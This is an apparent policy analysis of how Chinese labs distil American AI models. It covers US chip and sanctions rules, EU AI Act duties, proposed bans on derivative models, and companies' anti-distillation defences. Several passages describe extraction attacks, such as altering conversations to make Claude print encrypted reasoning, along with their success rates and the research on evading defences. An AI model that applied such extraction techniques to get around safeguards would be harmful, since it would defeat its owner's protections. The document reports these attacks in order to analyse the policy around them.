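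The third row is the difficult case. Just Security acknowledges that blocking would raise difficult questions for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends general licences, which exempt whole categories of dealings, and time for companies to wind down existing arrangements. A general licence for copies downloaded before the sanctions would protect existing users of K2.5, but not companies that wanted to adopt it later.

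### The rule on overseas computing

Chinese laboratories can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is

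$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760\text{ chips}$$

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with a similar rating, 2.7 times the threshold. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a laboratory might still rent fewer chips in each of several unlinked centres. That would be enough to generate training data but awkward for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

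Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about existing arrangements contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so it isn't a penalty for distillation. It also does little to stop a laboratory from collecting Claude's answers, because Anthropic's chips generate them. But it could delay the next open-weight model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

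Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but has already been delayed, partly because closed-model owners have got better at preventing distillation. One person familiar with the matter said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources and were made a week after the rule took effect. That same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, so the company can still release new models while a larger one is delayed.

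### Why the file is harder to reach

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Nobody could switch off K2.5 for everyone, because thousands of separate computers may hold a copy.

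American export rules also exempt published information, meaning information that anyone can get and share without restriction. If an American developer publishes a fine-tuned version of K2.5 online, foreigners can therefore download it without an export licence. The same developer might need a licence to send an unpublished version to Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List.

The one American export control written specifically for model weights also exempted published weights. BIS created it in January 2025 for very large closed models, including some trained abroad on American chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the wider rule that contained this control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. Even a control without the exemption would mainly restrict what Americans send abroad, so it wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

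Copies are also spread across many countries. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a valid American order to remove K2.5, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. Removing the Hugging Face page would inconvenience new users, especially with a file as large as K3's. But it wouldn't affect Cursor, which already has K2.5's weights inside Composer 2, or remove what Inkling learned from K2.5's answers.

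American law may protect the publication itself. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case, since nobody wrote them and people can't read them as they would a program. Moonshot probably couldn't claim this protection for what it does in China, but American users might have a claim of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it.

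The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law behind the House bill, has its own exception for "informational materials", such as publications and films. The President can't use the Act to restrict their import or export, whatever their format. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. Weights that anyone can download somewhat resemble a publication, but they also work like a machine part, and it's unclear which comparison a court would prefer. The exception wouldn't protect ordinary business dealings with Moonshot, such as a contract for technical support.

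### What China might restrict

The Chinese government has direct power over Chinese laboratories and may use it to keep their best models in China. In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times reports that the limits might apply only to future models and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary AI technology.

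In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system for releasing AI technology. Developers would only have to file a notice to release basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would be released only within China or not at all. If the strictest version of this plan had applied from the start, Thinking Machines and Cursor might never have had access to K2.5.

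By October the government had published a narrower proposal. It covers exports of 23 AI technologies and concentrates on cyber tools, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of this work, so the effect on open-weight releases will depend on whether the final rules cover general models or only specialised tools.

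Such limits could stop the next Kimi or GLM model from reaching foreign developers, but the K2.5 licence would still cover existing copies of that model, and people could go on fine-tuning them and training other models on their answers. Those copies would gradually become less useful as newer models overtook them, unless their users kept improving them. The limits could also reverse the usual chain. If a Chinese laboratory offered its best model only as a closed service, an American company could distil it and publish the result.

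### The dispute over sanctions

Supporters of sanctions disagree about what to punish. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would sanction laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation is unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that stopping Chinese distillation would slow China's progress but not end it. To impose these sanctions, the government would need evidence about accounts and false identities, which is much easier to get than evidence of what a model learned.

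In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. If he meant a statistical watermark, it probably wasn't Claude's, because Anthropic had promised one only for models released from August. He may have meant another company's watermark, or only that the models sounded alike.

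Calling distillation theft has legal consequences. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets, and IAPS wants Congress to declare that model extraction attacks count as such theft. The government would then not have to identify a trade secret in answers that anyone can buy. Sokhansanj fears that the same definition would spread to private lawsuits and give AI companies rights over their models' outputs that Congress never openly debated. Sokhansanj also thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or a bargaining tool than as a way to stop distillation.

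Nathan Lambert worries more about the effect on American research. In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that Congress won't ban open models outright but may create enough legal risk or paperwork to drive small developers away from Chinese models. Western academics and small companies would lose most because they have no immediate substitute. Lambert thinks a domestic one would take more than six months to build and establish. Chinese laboratories would probably keep distilling anyway.

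Lambert's concern applies much more to measures aimed at the weights than to Fedasiuk's proposal. Freezing Moonshot's American bank accounts needn't stop universities from using K2.5, provided the government says clearly that they may. If the government says nothing, a cautious university lawyer might forbid the model even though no law does.

Lambert also relays Kevin Xu's argument that laboratories relying on distillation never learn to take the lead themselves. Cutting them off could therefore slow them now but make them stronger rivals later. Zhipu's delay with GLM-5.5 fits the predicted slowdown, but it's too early to tell whether stronger rivals will follow.

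China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that the American threats had no factual or legal basis and promised "all necessary measures", according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Commentators in the same state-run newspaper described American pressure over Chinese models as protectionism. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, said the pressure was partly meant to protect leading American AI companies and would raise costs for other American businesses. Both the commentators and the American officials have an obvious national interest, but Lambert shares the commentators' concern about harm to American users.

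Sanctions also do little to stop capability from spreading inside China. According to an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, other Chinese laboratories pick up extracted capabilities from open-weight releases and published techniques. Sanctions on Moonshot wouldn't stop a laboratory in Shanghai from downloading K2.5, and that laboratory might never have used Claude itself.

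### The European Union as a recipient

A European developer can also download K2.5, but the EU's AI Act doesn't ask whether anyone distilled it unlawfully. The Act applies to a general-purpose model on the EU market wherever its provider is based, and the strictest duties depend on scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and saw about 30.5 trillion tokens, counting those used for its base model, while Inkling has 41 billion and saw 45 trillion:

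$$\text{K2.5: } 6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(30.5\times10^{12})\approx 5.9\times10^{24}$$

$$\text{Inkling: } 6\times(41\times10^{9})\times(45\times10^{12})\approx 1.1\times10^{25}$$

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which would raise both. On pre-training alone, Inkling exceeds the threshold and K2.5 doesn't, so the American model may face stricter European duties than the Chinese model it learned from.

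The Act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there for the EU to deal with, unless its model is open source and below the systemic-risk level. K3's licence probably wouldn't count as open source, because some companies need a separate agreement, so Moonshot would need a representative before placing K3 on the EU market.

If Moonshot ignored its duties, the European Commission could fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. Like an American claimant, the Commission would have trouble collecting money from a company with few local assets. A withdrawal order could end the model's sale and hosting in Europe, but it couldn't delete copies that people already had.

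National authorities in Europe have faced the same limit. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. The order covered only the service, so Italian developers could still download R1's weights and run them on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any of their users' data.

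## Rules that follow a model's descendants

A government that can't make Moonshot withdraw Kimi K2.5 can still set rules for which models its own agencies and suppliers use. It can extend those rules to models that other companies made from K2.5, but then it has to define what counts as a descendant, and someone has to check each model against the definition.

The United States has one such rule in force and several proposed. None would stop an American company from using a Chinese open-weight model for its private customers.

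| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Treatment of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, 2026 defence act | Law | Defense Department and its contractors | Covers "successor" AI, without a definition |
| Section 1651, Senate's 2027 defence bill | Proposed | The same | Covers "derivative" models, including distilled ones |
| Section 1652, same bill | Proposed | Contractors whose goods or services use AI | Requires them to disclose a model's lineage |
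| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | All federal agencies | Covers software that relies on a banned model |
| Public disclosure plan | Under discussion | American companies that use Chinese models | Not specified |

### The ban already in force

Section 1532 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* became law in December 2025. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, it bans AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use this AI to carry out Defense Department contracts. For example, a contractor's programmer can't use DeepSeek to write software for the Navy, but could use it for the company's own website.

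For AI from other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, the act only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance that excludes it. A contractor using Moonshot's K2.5 breaks section 1532 only if the Secretary has issued guidance that covers the model. Summaries of the act tend to omit this condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban that also covers systems from "covered nations", which include China. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* merges the two groups into one definition.

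The act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, but doesn't mention derivatives. The models DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 are covered because DeepSeek developed them. But DeepSeek didn't develop the model the s1 researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen on R1's reasoning traces, and it would be a stretch to call that model R1's successor. Freshfields expects difficult questions about how far "successor" extends.

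### The Senate's definition of a derivative

The U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June, would close this gap. Section 1651 would add ten developers to the ban: Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also ban any derivative of AI from those ten, DeepSeek or High Flyer's group.

The bill defines a derivative model as one whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" are "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. It lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, merging and "any other adaptation technique" as ways this can happen. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and merging combines the weights of several models.

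*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) paraphrases the bill's test as "substantially derived". The bill actually uses the word "material", which it doesn't define. That may set a lower bar, because a small part can be material if the model depends on it.

The Secretary would also have to issue the guidance that section 1532 only directs him to consider. The guidance would exclude StepFun's AI, for example, if he judged it a security risk. StepFun is one of the six companies in the September advisory but isn't among the ten named developers. Contractors would have 90 days to comply with the guidance, but they might get no grace period for the named developers' models. The bill leaves section 1532's 30-day deadline unchanged, and that deadline passed in January 2026, so on a literal reading the wider ban would start as soon as the bill became law.

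The full House had passed its own version of the defence act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A newer text of the whole act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Contractors should check that text before relying on the committee's definition.

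### Four models under that definition

| Model | Derivative under section 1651? | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A quantized copy of K2.5 | Yes | A comparison of weights |
| A fine-tune of K2.5, such as Composer 2 | Almost certainly | A comparison of weights, or the developer's admission |
| A model like Inkling, with a small supervised start on K2.5's answers | Depends on "material" | Training records and retraining experiments |
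| A model trained on that model's answers | Probably not, unless much of K2.5 came through | The same evidence for both steps |

**The quantized copy** is the easy case, because all its weights come from K2.5 and the bill names quantization. It would probably be covered even without the clause on derivatives, since it is still Moonshot's AI.

**The fine-tune**, Composer 2, was trained starting from K2.5's weights, and the definition is about where the weights came from. The bill also names fine-tuning. There is slightly more room for argument here because Cursor's Lee Robinson put K2.5's share of Composer 2's total compute at about 25%, so Cursor could say that it did most of the work. But a developer would need to change the model enormously before K2.5 stopped being a material part of it, and nobody has set a point at which that happens.

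The bill might or might not cover a model like Inkling. It names distillation, but the derived part must still be material. Thinking Machines trained the weights from scratch and used only a small fraction of post-training compute on K2.5's answers, which suggests that K2.5's part was minor. However, early examples can make later reinforcement learning far more productive, so that part may still be material.

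Whether a rule covers a descendant depends on how the regulator measures the teacher's contribution. The invented model described earlier rose from 40 to 75 points, and the teacher's share of that gain was between 5 and 25 points, or 14% to 71%. If the regulator set the threshold at 25%, the model could fall above or below it, depending on how the regulator credited the points that needed both stages.

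To make a reasonable judgment, an official would need to know how many K2.5 examples the developer used and on which subjects. The model's scores before and after training on those examples would also help, as would the scores of a smaller copy trained without them. An attribution test couldn't provide this information. Replacing K2.5's answers with another teacher's would be less useful, because equally good results would show only that the developer hadn't needed K2.5. The released weights would still have come partly from K2.5's answers.

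**The model trained on Inkling's answers** raises a question about counting generations. Suppose that each model gets 40% of its capability from its teacher, that these shares simply multiply, and that 25% counts as material:

| Generation after Kimi | Share from its own teacher | Share from Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 40% | 16% |
| Third | 40% | 6.4% |

The ban covers every later generation if officials compare each model with the one it was made from, but only the first if they compare each model with Kimi. The bill's wording favours the second reading, because it covers derivatives of AI *developed by* the named companies and doesn't mention derivatives of derivatives. The choice hardly matters for a fine-tune of a fine-tune, because its weights still descend directly from Kimi's.

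The bill could still apply to the later model by a second route. A company that "produces or provides" derivatives of a Chinese company's models itself becomes a covered company. If Inkling counted as a derivative of K2.5, Thinking Machines would be covered, and the Secretary could exclude its other models, including Inkling-Small, after judging them a security risk. A different company that trained only on Inkling would not be covered, because this clause also applies to only one generation of derivatives.

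Because of the word "provides", a cloud company that offers a quantized or fine-tuned copy of K2.5 could become a covered company without training anything.

### Proving a model's lineage

Section 1652 of the Senate bill would give the Defense Department some of the evidence it needs. Before a contractor could win, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI, it would have to submit a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what the system is made from. The list would include each model's supplier, origin, licence and "model lineage", and each dataset's creator, country of origin and processing history. The contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

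This is much more than Thinking Machines disclosed in its EU training summary, where it named no outside teacher. A complete entry for Inkling's training data should identify K2.5 as the source of some of the synthetic examples. But the bill doesn't define "lineage" or specify how many generations back it goes. And a contractor that buys a model can report only what the developer tells it. Moonshot has no duty to tell an American contractor whether K2.5 learned from Claude.

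The missing link to Claude wouldn't matter under section 1651. The ban follows Chinese developers' models, so K2.5 is on the list whether or not Moonshot distilled anyone's model. Because the rule is based on national origin, a Chinese laboratory that had never used an American model would face the same ban.

### Rules for other agencies and private companies

The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would extend restrictions to the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. According to Zhou, agencies would have to remove AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and stop buying software that relies on them. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to issue rules. Exceptions would cover law enforcement, national security and security research.

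The emphasis on software suits a product that runs K2.5 or a fine-tune of it, but it fits Inkling poorly, because a program can run Inkling without K2.5. Whether such a program "relies on" K2.5 would depend on the bill's definitions and the budget office's rules. Both this bill and section 1651 could therefore cover Composer 2, but they are much more likely to differ on Inkling.

The Trump administration has considered requiring private companies to disclose their use of Chinese models instead of banning it. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters report, cites three people who described the plan. Companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose this on their websites. The aim is to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.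 It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

Disclosure is less burdensome than a ban, but it is also hard to apply to a model's descendants, because a company may not know which model its software is built on. Airbnb knows that it uses Qwen, but a company that bought Composer 2 at launch wouldn't have known that it was using Kimi.

### The House committees' investigation

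Two House committees had been looking into such uses since April, when they wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the committees asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers. Airbnb had drawn attention the previous October, when its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry in July.

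The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their joint report on 20 November. They had reviewed documents, written answers and internal evaluations from the three companies, which also briefed them. They also heard from federal agencies, AI developers, security executives and academics, partly in classified or closed sessions.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. The committees found that low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. The committees had already conceded some of this in their letter to DoorDash, quoted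 in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

The committees saw internal records, so their findings are good evidence of why companies choose Chinese models. The findings are weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because the committees examined three companies, picked at least one of them because it had talked publicly about using Chinese models, and say that much of the use is hard to track.

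The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing it can then take months.

That argument is sound, and Composer 2 is a good example. But the committees say that each such product carries "the original model's training and behavior", and that claim is too broad if it covers models trained only on the original model's outputs. Inkling, for example, refuses harmful requests much more often than K2.5 does.

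The report makes 12 recommendations, including a group headed "Know What Is Running". Those Smalley lists include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, so the ban would apply well beyond the Defense Department. Extending it to descendants would require defining a descendant, which is hard to do, as the Senate's definition shows.

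### The European test for modified models

The EU's definition is much easier to apply, although it serves a different purpose. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The new provider's duties, such as documentation and a training summary, cover only the modification.

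For K2.5, using the earlier estimate of its pre-training compute, the threshold would be

$$\frac{5.9\times10^{24}}{3}\approx 2.0\times10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

Quantizing K2.5 takes almost no training, so whoever does it stays far below the threshold. If Robinson's 25% is right, Cursor used about three times K2.5's compute, or nine times the threshold, and would be Composer 2's provider on the EU market. Thinking Machines is Inkling's provider because it trained the model itself. A developer who trained a new model on Inkling's answers would be the new model's provider for the same reason.

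The EU test measures how much the modifier added, while the Senate's measures how much the ancestor contributed. Composer 2 shows that both can be large. Cursor's extra training would make Cursor responsible in Europe for what it changed, but probably would not exempt Composer 2 from the ban in the Senate bill.

A compute threshold is clear, but it misses short fine-tuning runs, like s1's, that add a lot of capability. The EU can tolerate this error because its test only determines who fills in the paperwork. A developer could easily evade a ban based on the same test by using more compute in training.

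### What the rules would cost

The case for extending a rule to a model's descendants is strongest when they contain its weights. A hidden behaviour in K2.5 could survive fine-tuning, and a ban on K2.5 alone would be pointless if a supplier could rename it and sell it to the Navy. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. If he is right, a voluntary rule wouldn't be enough.

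For models trained only on outputs, the security benefit is less certain and the costs are higher. Freshfields expects that contractors, including small subcontractors, will have to certify compliance with section 1532. A false certification can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties. If the government lost the whole value of a $200,000 subcontract, the firm could owe $600,000 before penalties. Reckless disregard of the truth is enough for liability, though an honest mistake is not, so a firm can't protect itself by failing to check whether it complies.

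Under section 1651, that firm would need to know whether anyone had trained its coding assistant on a Chinese model's answers. The records for most models on Hugging Face don't identify a training dataset. A large contractor can demand warranties from its suppliers, but a firm of ten people will probably avoid any open-weight model whose history it can't explain, including some that the rule doesn't cover.

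The ban could also remove some of the American substitutes that the House committees want. If Nathan Lambert is right that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, the Nemotron models would be derivatives under section 1651, and Nvidia would become a covered company. A competitor that distilled from the same Chinese models without disclosing it would appear not to be covered, at least until someone checked its bill of materials.

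The ban would affect academics less than its wording first suggests, because it applies to the Defense Department's own systems and to work under its contracts. A university could go on studying K2.5 with other money. Section 1532 doesn't mention grants, while Section 1650 of the Senate bill, on citing sources in AI outputs, expressly includes them. This suggests that the drafters would have named grants in Section 1532 if they had meant to cover them. The Secretary can waive the ban for valid scientific research, but only case by case.

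Under a contract, though, even a small academic model could be banned. The s1 model began with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so the versions trained on Gemini's and R1's reasoning traces would both be derivatives. A research group that hoped to work with the department later might avoid Qwen. Zhou expects a similar chilling effect on companies that serve federal agencies.

A narrower rule could cover only models that contain a listed model's weights. Officials could enforce it by comparing weights, and it would catch renamed copies such as Composer 2 at launch. But a supplier could avoid the rule by training new weights almost entirely on Kimi's answers and selling the result as a new model. Congress could close that gap by also covering models trained mainly on a listed model's answers, with a threshold such as half of all post-training examples. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary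 and a poor measure of capability, but a developer could check it against its own records before signing a contract, which it can't do with the word "material".

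## Acting before the weights are released

Until B's weights are public, A's owner decides who gets A's answers and what they contain. It can immediately close an account or hide A's reasoning, even if the customer is in Beijing. Once the weights are released, C's developer can learn from a copy of B on its own computers, and A's owner can no longer cut off access.

The defence has to work while the queries are arriving. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, but by then MiniMax already had millions of answers, and Anthropic could only stop it from getting more.

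### What the owner can do

| Measure | What a distiller can still do |
|---|---|
| Offer the model only to selected customers | Learn from the owner's older models or from another company's |
| Check identities and ban accounts | Open new accounts or buy access from resellers |
| Hide the reasoning | Train on final answers and summaries |
| Block requests that try to extract the reasoning | Keep trying other approaches |
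| Charge for blocked requests and lower usage limits | Pay more and collect more slowly |

A watermark isn't in the table because it doesn't prevent copying. It only helps the owner recognise a student afterwards.

The first measure is the most effective but also the most expensive. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which made it hard to distil but also kept it from ordinary customers. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* suggests that concern about distillation could lead to more releases like this.

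Owners who want to sell widely focus on protecting reasoning traces. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic tested how much these traces help a student model. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%.

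Anthropic's defences have three layers, the first of which controls access to Claude's reasoning. During a long conversation, Claude's service sends the customer's program the encrypted reasoning, and the program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers could alter the earlier conversation and get Claude to print the reasoning in readable form. The service now returns an error if anyone has changed the conversation.

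This check covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the programming interface. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On several models, an unrelated account can't use the encrypted reasoning, so a distiller whose account Anthropic bans can't continue the same transcripts from an unrelated account.

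The second layer is a pair of classifiers, programs that look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

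Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten old messages or change tools during a conversation. They can tell the service to discard the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the service would block 1,000 of every million honest requests, and customers would pay for the blocked requests.

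Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. Distillers are paying customers, so a company that does nothing to stop them saves the cost of defences and keeps the income.

OpenAI described similar defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service drops the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also bans whole networks of accounts at once, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

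O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning traces because customers pay for them and need them to supervise AI agents. An agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, so hiding it can let a mistake continue for longer. Owners could reduce this safety risk by monitoring the full traces themselves, which requires customers to trust them, or by showing the traces to vetted customers, whom they would have to trust.

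### How much the defences achieve

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as "10 to 100 times lower" numbers of extracted reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the reduction if its classifiers missed a method.

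A large cut can still leave a useful amount of data. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A 90% cut to those exchanges would leave 2.3 million, and a 99% cut would leave 230,000. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 samples, and the s1 project improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000. So a 99% cut might prevent broad copying but still leave enough to teach a narrow skill.

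O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 500 tries for each success instead of two. Ten million tries would still produce 20,000 successes, but that many attempts would be hard to hide. The low success rate and the account bans therefore make each other more effective. These results come from OpenAI's own attacks, though, and outsiders may find better ones.

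It is less clear how much a distiller loses by having to use summaries. Anthropic's two scores differ by 8.6 points, but the share of the gain lost depends on the student's score before training, which Anthropic doesn't give. Summaries provided 58% of the gain from full traces if that score was 60%, but only 17% if it was 70%.

On cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI also found that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

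Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They argue that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, whereas a real developer would continue with reinforcement learning. Some defences that looked effective at first failed after this further training. Simple methods using data that closed models' services readily provided improved student models' reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces.

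A likely reason is that a student model needs only a rough start before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and different tasks. But the paper gives good reason not to assume that cutting stolen traces by 99% cuts transferred capability by 99%. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that examine batches of requests together could work better.

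### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best public evidence that the defences slowed a particular model is that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its November release. Two people told Reuters about the delay, but only one attributed part of it to safeguards against distillation, according to the version of the report in The Business Times. Zhipu did not immediately respond.

The November rule on overseas computing is a poor explanation for the missed date, because it took effect only on the 19th. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If those dates are right, the safeguards can account for at most the delay from November to the end of December, which is less than two months.

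Some of that delay may be ordinary. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, and large training runs often take longer than planned. The source said "partly", and nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether that means a week or most of the delay.

The source's motives are also hard to judge. An insider has little reason to admit that the company depends on competitors' models, which makes the account more believable. But an insider also has a motive to blame a competitor's safeguards, because that is more flattering than blaming the company's own engineers.

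The safeguards will get harder to separate from the chip rules. IAPS notes that distillation at scale takes substantial computing, so a laboratory short of chips can make less use of the answers it collects. A laboratory that can't distil needs more computing to reach the same level. Facing both restrictions could therefore delay a laboratory by more than the sum of the delays each would cause alone.

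A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead, as Constantin reports. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

If the report is accurate, the defences at Anthropic and OpenAI had an effect, but Moonshot made up some of the loss elsewhere. Anthropic had warned in October that attackers would move to models with weaker protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attacks, but this helps only if each company acts on it, and none gets the full benefit of its own spending.

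### What a three-month delay buys

Suppose that A's owner releases one model in January and a better one in July. Without added defences, B's developer would match each model six months after its release, and C's developer would match it three months after that. In July, once B has matched the January model, A's owner adds defences that lengthen the step from A to B by three months.

| Capability of | Reaches B | Reaches C | B, with the defences | C, with the defences |
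|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's January model | July | October | July | October |
| A's July model | January | April | April | July |

The defences make C trail A by twelve months instead of nine. During the extra three months, A's owner has less competition, and defenders can use A to find and fix software flaws before anyone can download a comparable model. If the defences keep working, every later generation also arrives three months late, so the gap stays at twelve months.

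The first row doesn't change. B's July weights are already public, so C's developer finishes on time and others can keep fine-tuning those weights. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, similarly argues that Chinese laboratories keep what they gain from distilling each generation of American models, even if defences later improve.

The example also assumes that B's developer has no good alternative. Suppose it could have matched A's July model in eight months without distilling anything. Distillation was then saving only two months, and even a perfect defence could delay B by no more than two. In general, if the defences slow distillation by $d$ months and distillation was saving $s$ months, the delay to B is

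$$\min(d,s)$$

This limit matters because, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee, distillation is far from the only factor in Chinese laboratories' progress.

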